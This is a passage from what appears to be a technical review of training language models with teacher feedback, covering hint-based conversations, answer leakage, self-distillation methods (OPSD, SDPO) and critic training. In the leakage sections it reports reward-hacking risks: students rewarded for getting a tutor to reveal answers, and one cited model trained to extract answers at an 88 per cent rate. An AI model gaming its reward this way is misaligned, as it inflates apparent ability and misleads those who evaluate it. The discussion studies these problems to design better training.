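| Feedback from its best teacher | 60.5 (+36.9) | 68.7 (+35.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

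About half of the gain with the best teacher therefore also appeared without any feedback. The last row slightly overstates the teachers' benefit, because Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. Feedback from a copy of the student added little beyond what the instruction to revise achieved alone, which shows how much the method depends on privileged information when one model plays both roles.

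These figures affect how to interpret DeepMind's comparison between trained and untrained students. Both get the same number of attempts, which is fair, but a student that has learned to change its answer gets more out of ten attempts than one that repeats itself, even if it ignores what the teacher writes. The DeepMind papers compare different ways of training but don't report how the trained students fare when the teacher only tells them to try again. Cook and colleagues measured a rising probability of the correct answer, which suggests that the content of the replies does matter. Song and colleagues have more direct evidence from training. When they replaced the critiques with a sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct, the student they were training to absorb feedback learned less.

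Cupiał and colleagues also found that differences between students explained 80 to 96 per cent of the variation in gains, while differences between teachers explained 1 to 13 per cent. Models that solved more problems were not reliably better teachers. When two teachers were compared with the same student on Omni-MATH, the one that scored lower on its own was more helpful about 41 per cent of the time. Still, moving a student from its worst teacher to its best raised its final accuracy by 9 to 16 points, depending on the test. A student that can't use feedback gains little from any teacher, and the DeepMind training addresses this weakness.

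### How often does the teacher give the answer away?

Klissarov and colleagues checked for leakage by searching each of the teacher's replies for the solution and by asking a language model whether the reply revealed it. Together, the two checks flagged an average of 0.3 per cent of cases. The teachers were Gemini models and GPT-5, which follow instructions well. Weaker teachers leak more. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), up to 8 per cent of the hints from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters contained the final answer word for word, despite an instruction to withhold it, compared with about 2 per cent for a model with 70 billion parameters.

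The amount of leakage depends heavily on how leakage is defined, because a reply can make a problem trivial without containing the answer. Cupiał and colleagues print a conversation about an ARC-AGI puzzle in which the student has to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross. The teacher states the correct rotation for each copy and tells the student to assemble the grid, which the student does correctly. The teacher's reply contains the entire rule that the puzzle is meant to test, but a search for the finished grid would not detect it.

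Researchers who study tutoring systems for people define leaks more broadly. The rubric of *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts near-equivalents of the answer and any key intermediate result the student was supposed to derive. If the question is 2 × 12, "20 + 4" is a leak. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) also counts hints that narrow the search so far that the learner no longer works out the key step. By these standards, some replies that Klissarov and colleagues print as examples of good teaching might well be leaks. In one, the teacher tells the student which term to remove from an equation.

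A definition of leaks this broad may be too strict for training a model. The teacher has to tell the student something it doesn't know for the conversation to be useful, and the correct next step is often the most useful thing to tell it. The harm from a leak depends on whether the student can do the step itself next time, which a count of leaks doesn't measure.

The chance of a leak also grows with the length of a conversation. If the 0.3 per cent refers to single replies, and leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one leak in nine replies is 2.7 per cent. Cupiał and colleagues found leaks in up to 5 per cent of replies, using a judge that looked for confidential information that trivially helped the student. At that rate, the chance over nine replies is 37 per cent. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) describes a learner who asks for one intermediate step per session, so that no single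 session reveals much.

The greatest uncertainty is how much the teacher leaks to students after training. Klissarov and colleagues measured leakage with models before any reinforcement learning. Training rewards whatever leads to a correct answer, including getting the teacher to say it. *Leaks by Installments* cites an experiment in which a student model, fine-tuned to extract answers, reached a leakage rate of 88 per cent with an ordinary tutor. The DeepMind students weren't trained to extract answers, but their reward doesn't discourage it, and Q-priming makes them ask more questions.

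### Paying less for an assisted answer

Even without leakage, training can produce a student that does well only with help. For example, training with critiques barely improved the first answers that Song and colleagues' student gave to logic puzzles. To improve unassisted accuracy, *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) uses conversations that follow the same pattern as DeepMind's, but gives a smaller reward for a correct answer if the teacher has helped.

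The reasoning is simple. If a correct second answer earns as much as a correct first one, the student loses nothing by failing at first and waiting for a hint. It can increase its reward by getting better at using hints, which is often easier than getting better at the problems. Liu and colleagues therefore reward each attempt separately, so that a failed first answer earns nothing even if the conversation ends well. They then set the rewards as follows:

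$$r^{(1)}=\delta^{(1)},\qquad r^{(k)}=\mu_{k-1}\,\delta^{(k)}\quad\text{for } k\ge 2$$

Here $\delta^{(k)}$ is 1 if attempt $k$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $\mu_{k-1}$ is the average reward over all earlier attempts in the same batch of problems.

Suppose the batch has 10 problems and the student solves 4 of them at once. These earn 1 each, and the average over the 10 attempts is 0.4. A correct second attempt at one of the other 6 problems therefore earns 0.4. If 3 of the 6 now succeed, the total reward is 4 + 3 × 0.4 = 5.2 over 16 attempts, an average of 0.325. This is what a correct third attempt would earn. (In their experiments, Liu and colleagues stopped after two.)

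The further an answer's reward lies above the average, the more strongly an update favours that answer. The table continues the example and compares this difference under three rules, both when 3 of the 6 second attempts succeed and when all 6 do. The values are those before the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

| Reward for a correct second attempt | First-attempt success (3 of 6) | Assisted success (3 of 6) | First-attempt success (6 of 6) | Assisted success (6 of 6) |
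|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, 1 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fixed reduction, 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| SocraticPO, 0.4 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.600 | 0 |

In the first case, SocraticPO's rule counts an independent success nine times as much as an assisted one. In the second case, the hints are so good that everyone succeeds with them, so assisted answers no longer influence the student. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, assisted answers never count against the student, but they count less the later they come, and their weight approaches zero as the hints become good enough for everyone to succeed.

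The experiments used multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. The student was Qwen3 4B, and the teacher was either a copy of it or the stronger Qwen3.5 27B. Before training, the student averaged 54.8 per cent across the four subjects. Training with Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no teacher, raised this to 73.9 per cent. The next table shows the averages after training with a teacher.

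| Reward for an assisted answer | Teacher: copy of the student | Teacher: Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 71.9 | 70.6 |
| Fixed reduction to 0.8 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| SocraticPO | 75.0 | 76.2 |

With the full reward, the student performed worse than if it had been trained without a teacher, and the stronger teacher harmed performance more than the weaker one. During training, the student's ability to answer with help rose quickly, but its unassisted accuracy did not. Under SocraticPO's rule, the stronger teacher produced the better student. This would be expected if better hints make dependence more rewarding, and if the reduced reward removes that incentive while keeping the benefit of better hints. The hints were also necessary, since a version with a fixed instruction to try again reached only 70.6 per cent.

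The harm from the full reward is better established than the benefit of SocraticPO. Students trained with the full reward scored lower than those trained with SocraticPO's rule, by 3.1 points with one teacher and 5.7 with the other. The best version of SocraticPO beat Reinforce++ by 2.4 points on average, but more than half of that gain came from chemistry, where another method, based on self-distillation, scored higher than SocraticPO. The tests are also small. The biology test has 50 questions, so the 2.1-point gain there amounts to about one question.

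These results help explain Cook and colleagues' results. Their discount of 0.7 per turn resembles the fixed reduction to 0.8, which left Qwen's unassisted accuracy close to its accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning. Gemma's first answers were likewise about as good after conversational training as after training on single answers. The models and tasks differ, so the parallel is only suggestive, but a mild discount seems too weak to turn assisted accuracy into unassisted accuracy.

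Song and colleagues had pursued the same goal by taking the answer that the student wrote after the critique and training the student to give that answer to the original question without the critique. On the knights and knaves puzzles, this raised unaided accuracy to 80.2 per cent, more than twice what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. On MATH500 the gain was again small, from 52.6 to 54.8 per cent.

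If the critique leads to a correct answer every time, SocraticPO deliberately does not update the student on those answers, because reinforcing them would only strengthen its use of critiques. For Song and colleagues this is the ideal case, since every corrected answer shows what the student should have written at the start. They compare the corrected answer's reward with the average reward of the first attempts, so the update disappears only when the student no longer needs the critique. Reducing the reward for helped answers is therefore one way to solve a problem that arises when training reinforces answers while the hint is present.

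### Should the teacher see the answer?

Liu and colleagues also compared teachers that saw the correct answer with teachers that did not. In most cases, the student became less accurate when its teacher had the answer. This seems to contradict the DeepMind papers, whose method is to give the teacher a solution.

Much of the contradiction arises because the papers measure different things. The DeepMind papers mainly report assisted accuracy over up to ten turns, with an informed teacher present. By that measure, a hint is good if it leads to a correct answer, whether or not the student learns anything it could use again. SocraticPO measures how well the student answers alone. A hint that points straight to the right option raises assisted accuracy but doesn't help the student answer alone, and may even do harm, because the student is rewarded for an answer it hasn't understood.

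The teachers also differed in how well they withheld the answer. DeepMind's leaked it in 0.3 per cent of cases, by a narrow definition. Liu and colleagues give no leakage rate, but they used much smaller models, which they suspect passed on hints specific to the solution. Their prompt was also fairly permissive. They told the teacher to prefer hints over revealing the answer directly, whereas Klissarov and colleagues told theirs not to reveal it. The answers to multiple-choice questions are also especially easy to give away. Once the student's first answer is ruled out, three options remain, and a guess succeeds a third of the time. A hint that rules out one more raises this to half.

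Liu and colleagues offer a second explanation: a teacher with the answer may stop examining the student's reasoning and work backwards from the answer to a hint. In a conversation they print, the student has attributed one material's density to another, and the teacher points to the table row that shows the mistake. A teacher can spot that error from the question and the student's text alone. A teacher that knows the right option is B might instead steer the student towards B and leave the misreading uncorrected.

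There is little evidence that a full solution would avoid this problem by letting the teacher compare it with the student's work step by step. When Cupiał and colleagues tested Gemma 4 teachers on Omni-MATH problems, the complete solution was no more useful than the final answer alone. Averaged over ten attempts, the students' accuracy was 42.8 per cent when the teacher had neither, 47.5 per cent when it had the answer and 47.1 per cent when it had the solution.

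In their other results, the effect of access on assisted accuracy varied by task. On Linguini, where the teachers could rarely work out the answer themselves, seeing it raised the students' final accuracy from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent. On ARC-AGI, it raised accuracy from 36.2 to 40.8 per cent. On Codeforces, where the teachers already had the test results, a reference solution added less than one point to the average over ten attempts. Leakage may explain part of the large gain on Linguini, since even a leakage rate of a few per cent per reply adds up quickly. Still, it is plausible that the answer helps a teacher that would otherwise not know what is wrong, and adds little for one that can find the mistake without it.

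Liu and colleagues don't think giving the teacher the answer is harmful in itself. In one of their comparisons, with Qwen3 8B as its own teacher in chemistry, access to the answer substantially improved the guidance. The three studies and the test by Cupiał and colleagues suggest that access makes a teacher's feedback more accurate but also more likely to leak the answer. Which effect is larger depends on how difficult the task is for the teacher and how well the teacher follows instructions. Access is probably worth the risk if the student will always have an informed teacher. The case for it is weaker if the student has to work alone, and then depends on keeping leakage low and rewarding assisted answers less.

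No one has yet directly tested how the teacher's access to the answer affects the student. A direct test would train the same student twice with the same teacher, giving the teacher the answer in only one run, and report assisted accuracy, unassisted accuracy and leakage under both a narrow and a broad definition. In the DeepMind papers, the teacher always has privileged information during training. SocraticPO includes a version without it, but does not measure leakage, and its teacher is less capable than Gemini. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a separate model reads the solution and the student's failed attempts, then writes a few short rules for the task. The student sees these rules only on tasks it mostly fails.

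Newer generations of models have overtaken the students in all three studies (Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 4B). Cupiał and colleagues' tests of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 show that more recent models also differ widely in how well they use feedback, but those tests involved no training. A more basic limit is that all three studies use tasks with checkable answers. The verifier supplies the reward and also determines when the teacher speaks. Even the SocraticPO teachers that weren't given the answer were told in their prompt that the student was wrong. On a task that nobody can check, a teacher would have to work that out itself.

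## How does a teacher that has read the solution correct a student token by token?

When a teacher comments on a finished attempt in conversation, the student has to work out which steps the comment applies to. A teacher that supplies token probabilities instead of comments can correct the attempt at every position. Developers already use this method widely. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3 among the models trained with it, normally with a separate teacher. In a newer version, the teacher is a copy of the student that has the solution in its prompt. Researchers disagree about how well this version works and why.

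### Scoring the student's own text

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher or a person wrote. That text is usually correct, so the student gets no practice at continuing after a mistake. When it later works alone and makes one, it is in a situation that its training didn't cover. Song and Zheng describe on-policy distillation as a response to this mismatch. It repeats three steps:

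1. The student reads a problem and writes its own attempt.
2. The teacher processes the same attempt and computes, at each position, its probabilities for the next token, given everything the student wrote before that point.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

The size of the correction depends on how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $q$ and $\pi$ again standing for the teacher's and the student's probabilities, the divergence from teacher to student is

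$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a q(a)\,\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

It is zero when the teacher and student agree and positive otherwise. It differs from the distillation loss in the first section by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so a student that minimises one also minimises the other.

Suppose the student has written "17 × 4 =" and only two continuations are possible. The student gives 58 a probability of 0.7 and 68 a probability of 0.3. A teacher with the correct working in its prompt gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

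$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7}+0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3}\approx -0.25+0.78=0.53$$

The divergence is in nats because the logarithm is natural. For each token, the slope of the divergence with respect to the student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. The slope is +0.5 for 58 and −0.5 for 68, so the update lowers the logit for 58 and raises the logit for 68. If the update changed each logit by 0.25, the student's probabilities would become 0.59 and 0.41, and the divergence would fall to 0.31. Real updates are much smaller and change parameters that also affect every other token.

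Some versions of the method reward only the token the student wrote, using $\log q-\log\pi$. The reward would be ln(0.2/0.7), or −1.25, for writing 58 and +0.98 for writing 68.

The order of the two distributions in the formula matters. Suppose a problem has two equally good methods, and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5. If the student chooses one of them 99 per cent of the time, the divergence is 1.61 nats in the order above, known as forward KL, and 0.64 nats in the opposite order, known as reverse KL. Forward KL therefore penalises the student more heavily for settling on one continuation when the teacher gives substantial probability to several.

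### One model in both roles

On-policy distillation usually requires a second, larger model. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement with on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student receives only the problem. The teacher is the same model, prompted with the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to understand that solution and then solve the problem in its own way. The teacher never writes its own solution. The instruction is there so that the student's attempt follows naturally from the prompt when the teacher scores it.

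With $x$ for the problem, $y^*$ for the reference solution and $\hat y$ for the student's attempt, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<n})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\bigr)\right]$$

This is the divergence at each position, averaged over the attempt and then over many problems and attempts. The two conditions differ only in $y^*$. Gradients, the slopes that determine each update, pass only through the student. If they also passed through the teacher, training could reduce the divergence by making the teacher ignore the solution. Zhao and colleagues also froze the teacher's parameters at their initial values, which made training more stable.

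OPSD gives the student far more feedback than GRPO, which gives one reward per attempt. An OPSD attempt of 1,024 tokens produces 1,024 corrections whether or not its answer is right, and each correction covers a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. GRPO's reward is useless when all the attempts at a problem earn the same. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, this happened in more than half of GRPO's batches within 100 steps.

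Many of these corrections concern style. With a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters, the average divergence between teacher and student was 0.85 nats at words such as "wait", "so" and "maybe", and 0.14 at mathematical ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped how much any one vocabulary item could contribute to the divergence at a position. Without the cap, the student's accuracy eventually collapsed.

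Three Qwen3 models trained on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, American mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over twelve attempts per problem.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Fine-tuning on solutions | GRPO, best scores | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best scores |
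|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning on the solutions made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being short, which taught the student to write less and so to reason less and make more mistakes. OPSD used the same solutions without this effect. It clearly beat GRPO on the smallest model. On the two larger ones, its lead depends on the last column, which uses the best stage of training for each competition, so no single trained model had those averages. After 100 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model had gained 0.2 points.

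The more convincing advantage is efficiency. OPSD needed one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000, or up to 125 times as much generated text. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, Robert and Qader (2026) put a complete run on the smallest model at about fifteen minutes on four H100 processors. They also point out that the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in text. When another group gave both methods the same generation budget, one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step 11.2, because OPSD has to run the attempt through the teacher as well as the student.

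The choice of divergence also mattered. With forward KL, the smallest model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7 to 43.9 per cent in 50 steps, then fell to 41.1. With reverse KL, it rose only to 37.5 before falling to 35.0.

### Turning feedback into token probabilities

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt instead of a reference solution, which would have to be supplied. The method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), appeared in the same month as OPSD. It is the self-distillation method that scored higher than SocraticPO in chemistry.

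In one example from the SDPO paper, the student has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." A copy of the student with this feedback in its prompt then scores the first answer again, rather than writing a second one as it would in a conversation. Its probabilities barely change for most of the line but drop sharply where the student extended the range to include n. Training then lowers the student's own probability of writing those tokens when it has only the question.

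The feedback can be an error message, a list of failed tests or one of the student's own successful attempts at the same problem. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, SDPO raised the score of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 41.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the student on the informed teacher's corrected programs reached 42.7 per cent, so SDPO's scoring of the student's own text worked better than giving the student better text to copy.

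Hübotter and colleagues also averaged all the corrections in an attempt into a single number, as GRPO does with its reward. The student did better than with GRPO but worse than with separate corrections, so the content of the feedback and the density of the signal both contributed. The two kinds of feedback also complemented each other. After 60 steps, students had reached 39.9 per cent with error messages and test results alone, 42.6 with their own successful attempts alone, and 48.3 with both.

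SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the model must already be good at using feedback in its prompt, because the copy needs this ability to act as a teacher. They tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

Students trained with SDPO on science questions and tool use also wrote answers less than a third as long as those from students trained with GRPO, and were more accurate on most of the tasks. Hübotter and colleagues consider this more efficient reasoning. They print a wrong chemistry answer from the GRPO model, which contains "Wait" 25 times, next to a much shorter, correct one from the SDPO model. But the shorter answer picks the option that falls within a typical range, which happens to be right, without calculating the value.

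### How an informed teacher discourages checking

Shortening a model's reasoning helps only if the missing part was not needed. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested this by training five models that reason at length before they answer, four from the Qwen3 family and one OLMo, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse on the three competitions that Zhao and colleagues used, with relative losses of 1 to 17 per cent. The largest loss was for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose score fell from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent.

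To find out whether the solution was to blame, they varied the teacher of this smallest model.

| Teacher | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2 |
| Qwen3 8B with the problem only | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 8B with the problem and the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student with the problem and the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher improved the student when the teacher had not seen the solution, but made the student worse when it had. All three trained students wrote at most 4,096 tokens per attempt during training, so the short attempts can't fully explain this difference.

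These results conflict less with Zhao and colleagues' than it first appears, because the harm occurs when the teacher scores the student's long reasoning. Qwen3 models have a long-reasoning setting, called thinking mode, that can be switched on or off. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues left it on for the teacher but switched it off for the student during training and on again for the test. When Kaur and colleagues switched it off during training, the 4-billion model went from 59.1 to 59.0 per cent, close to Zhao and colleagues' gain of 0.2 points on the same model. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the same contrast for the smallest model, which got worse with thinking on during training and gained 4.1 points on AIME 2025 when only the teacher had it on.

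The damage also depended on how much the student could write in the test. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the trained models did as well as the original models or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse with a limit of 32,000 or more, because the original models used the extra space to find and correct mistakes.

The word counts are consistent with this. Verification words such as "check" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually" fell only slightly, from 6.45 to 6.29. The answers also became shorter, so the trained models wrote on average 8.8 fewer verification words and 23.5 fewer backtracking words per answer.

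A teacher that has read the solution doesn't need words like "wait", which a student uses when it stops to check its work. Suppose the student has correctly written that 17 × 4 is 68 but isn't sure, and gives "wait" a probability of 0.10 as its next token. A teacher with the solution in its prompt might give it 0.01. Training then makes the student less likely to stop and check at such points. This does no harm on this problem, but on the next one the student may have written 58, and it will be less likely to notice the mistake.

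A teacher that has read the solution can discourage a student from checking its work even when the student is wrong. Kaur and colleagues give an example from an attempt at a geometry problem that ended in a wrong answer. When the student wrote "But wait", the teacher gave "wait" about 140 times less probability than the student did. In another attempt, which succeeded, the teacher gave about 300,000 times less probability than the student did to a "but" that introduced a correction. This is probably because the teacher's probabilities describe how a model that has read the solution would continue the text, not whether the student's doubt is justified.

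Robert and Qader connect this to an older problem in robotics. A driving program can learn from a teacher that has an exact map of the surrounding traffic, because the program can recover most of that map from its own camera. But if the teacher acts on something the student cannot find out, copying the teacher produces bad decisions. For example, a student may be unable to tell in advance whether method A or method B will solve a problem, when each is right half the time. The teacher always goes straight to the right one, so the closest the student can get to copying it is to choose at random. Trying A, checking the result and switching to B if necessary would work better, but the teacher never demonstrates this. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* calls the remaining difference between student and teacher an irreducible imitation gap.

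Kaur and colleagues argue that the loss of checking and the loss of accuracy go together, but they don't claim to have proved that one caused the other. Giving the teacher the full solution did more harm than giving it only the final answer, and it also shortened the student's responses more. A direct test would be to remove only the corrections on words such as "wait". They note that a later version of OPSD switches off the teacher's corrections on such words to keep training stable, which suggests that Zhao's group ran into the same problem.

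### Does the student learn anything from the solution?

Shrestha and Tessier tested whether a student improves because its teacher has the solution. They took the solution away or replaced it with the solution to a different problem. They trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 mathematics problems, with its thinking mode off in both training and testing. The averages cover the three competitions and MATH-500.

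| Teacher | What the teacher read besides the problem | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.6 |
| Thinking off | Correct solution | 59.5 |
| Thinking off | Solution to a different problem | 67.6 |
| Thinking on | Correct solution | 59.4 |
| Thinking on | Nothing | 60.3 |

Students improved by about 24 points when the teacher had the correct solution, and by at least as much when it did not. A plausible explanation is that training recovered an ability the model already had. Without further training, Qwen3 8B scored 75.8, 65.6 and 43.9 per cent on the three competitions in Zhao and colleagues' tests with thinking mode on. Shrestha and Tessier trained the same model, and their best student scored 71.9, 61.7 and 42.2 per cent with thinking mode off, which is close to those scores but not above them.

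To examine this more closely, they split the teacher's correction into two parts. With $T$ for the probabilities of the teacher that has the solution, $N$ for those of the same teacher without it, and $S$ for the student's,

$$\log T-\log S=(\log T-\log N)+(\log N-\log S)$$

The first part comes from the solution. The second is the difference between a thinking teacher and a student that has to answer directly. If the teacher gives 68 a probability of 0.8 with the solution and 0.5 without it, and the student gives it 0.3, the total correction of 0.98 is 0.47 from the solution plus 0.51 from that difference. In the experiment with a thinking teacher, the solution accounted for 46 per cent of the initial correction in mathematics and 39 per cent in science. During training, the student's probabilities moved more in the direction of the second part.

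Shrestha and Tessier do not treat this as proof. When they computed the same directions from unrelated problems, the student's changes matched those almost as well, so the match is little evidence of what the student took from any particular problem. They also trained each version only once and used only Qwen3 models. Qwen is a poor basis for general conclusions because, as Robert and Qader point out, even random training signals have raised its scores but not those of Llama or OLMo. The result was also not uniform, since on some of the competitions, smaller students with a thinking teacher did benefit from the correct solution.

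Other groups have found similar results for Qwen. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, found that another problem's solution can provide useful supervision. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), a Qwen student gained only about 0.6 points more when the teacher had a full solution than when it had none, a difference small enough to be chance. Even a teacher with a wrong answer in its prompt improved the student. For another model, SmolLM3, the full solution added 2.0 points.

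Similar training does not always produce these gains. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports training with thinking mode off for both teacher and student, the arrangement in which Shrestha and Tessier's student gained 24 points. The student's average score over five competitions, including three more recent ones, fell from 16.1 per cent to between 13.9 and 15.4 per cent during the first 100 steps. When the student was tested with thinking on, its average hardly changed. The two recipes differ in their details, and because results can vary this much between recipes, the method is hard to judge from any one of them.

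There is also good evidence that a student can learn the content of a solution. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a task that requires calculations in base 9. Before training, the teacher with the full solution in its prompt wrote 18 per cent of its calculations in base 9. A student trained with a frozen teacher ended at 7 per cent. The student's share rose to 89 per cent when the teacher's parameters slowly followed the student's, and to 100 per cent when they were updated faster. It stayed below 4 per cent when the teacher's prompt contained only the final answer.

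The base 9 result probably differs from the others because the model rarely used this convention of its own accord and could find it only in the worked solution. Qwen3 can already solve many competition problems if it reasons at length, so almost any teacher that reasons at length will bring out this ability. The base 9 result also suggests that updating the teacher matters more than it seemed to in SDPO. There, the student scored 48.8 per cent with a frozen teacher and 49.3 per cent with one that slowly followed the student. With a teacher that followed without delay, the score reached only 36.1 per cent, and training eventually broke down.

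### What to show the teacher, and when to follow it

Robert and Qader say developers should not use OPSD "naively" in production. Their main worry is that the student's range of solutions narrows even when its average score rises. In one experiment they cite, self-distillation raised Qwen3 8B's single-attempt accuracy from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but lowered the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts would succeed from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The model had become more reliable on problems it could usually solve, but no longer solved some that it used to solve occasionally.

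They argue that privileged information helps only if the student could work it out at test time. A plan or a hint meets this condition better than a finished answer. In the comparison they find most informative, a critic model copied the correct steps of the student's attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The student scored 5.3 points higher when its teacher read this version than when its teacher read the reference solution. The reference solution shifted the teacher's probabilities at every token, including the correct ones, while the rewritten attempt shifted them mainly where the student had gone wrong.

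The principle is less settled than Robert and Qader suggest. They rank the bare final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher. In an experiment they cite, which used a stronger teacher, students scored 59.5 per cent when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw no extra information, and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints. In Kaur and colleagues' self-distillation, however, the final answer did less damage than the full solution. The principle also does not explain why another problem's solution should help at all.

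Other remedies leave the solution in the prompt and weaken its influence. One computes the teacher's probabilities twice, first with half of the solution and then with all of it, and sets the student's target 60 per cent of the way from the first set to the second. If the teacher gives the token 68 a probability of 0.5 with half the solution and 0.8 with the whole, the target is 0.68. This reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20 per cent. Another remedy gives a copy of the model the answer without the problem, to find out which tokens the answer makes more likely regardless of any reasoning, and removes that effect from the correction.

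A third approach is to train on only some of the teacher's token-level corrections. Robert and Qader cite an estimate that only about half of the corrections push the student towards a right answer, and that using only those would improve the signal ten- to fifteenfold. But the estimate depends on knowing how each attempt turned out, and no one has yet used it to build a training method that comes close to that improvement.

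Some groups have dropped the reference solution. In *B-OPSD* (2026), the model writes a short brief about the problem, and the teacher's prompt includes this brief but no verified answer. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still checks the outcome but replaces the solution with a short outline selected from the model's own attempts. If such methods hold up, much of what an informed teacher contributes in self-distillation doesn't depend on having the answer.

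How much of the solution the teacher sees can also change during training. In *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the more of the solution the teacher read, the further its probabilities moved from the student's, and that showing all of it was not reliably best. In their system, a small controller shows the teacher more of the solution when the student's progress stalls and less when the student is learning quickly. According to Robert and Qader, this improved accuracy by between 0.95 and 2.33 points on the three Qwen3 models.

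## Can the teacher be trained by how much its student improves?

The methods described so far train the student, while the teacher stays fixed or is a copy of the student. A developer can instead keep the student fixed and train the teacher to give the feedback that helps that student most. This requires only a student to practise on and a way to check that student's answers, so the developer doesn't need examples of good teaching or anyone to judge the teacher's replies.

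### Rewarding a critic for the revised answer

*RL4F* (2023) describes an early version of this approach. A fixed GPT-3 used a critic model's critiques to repair its answers, and the critic learned from the results by reinforcement learning. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. A generator, Qwen2.5-Coder, writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator writes a second version. The critic starts as a copy of the generator. It isn't given the test results when it writes its comments, and it earns a reward of 1 if the second version passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

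This rewards the final result rather than the improvement, but here the two are equivalent. The critic writes several critiques of each draft, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Subtracting the draft's own score from every reward lowers the average by the same amount, so each critique's weight in training stays the same. A critique that leads the generator to replace a correct program with a wrong one still gets a lower reward than one that leaves the program correct. The distinction matters when developers train the model that receives the criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) points out that a wrong final answer can then mean either that the model never solved the problem or that it abandoned a correct answer under criticism.

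The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, as percentages of all programs.

| Feedback on the first program | Correct after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.9 | | |
| Untrained critic | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Untrained critic that has seen the test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Critic fine-tuned on critiques written with test results | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
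| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.2 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

After reinforcement learning, the critic helped as much without the test results as an untrained critic did with them. A critic fine-tuned to imitate an informed critic repaired more programs than the untrained one but also broke more, and only the reward for working programs reduced the number broken. The critic trained with reinforcement learning also improved programs written by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

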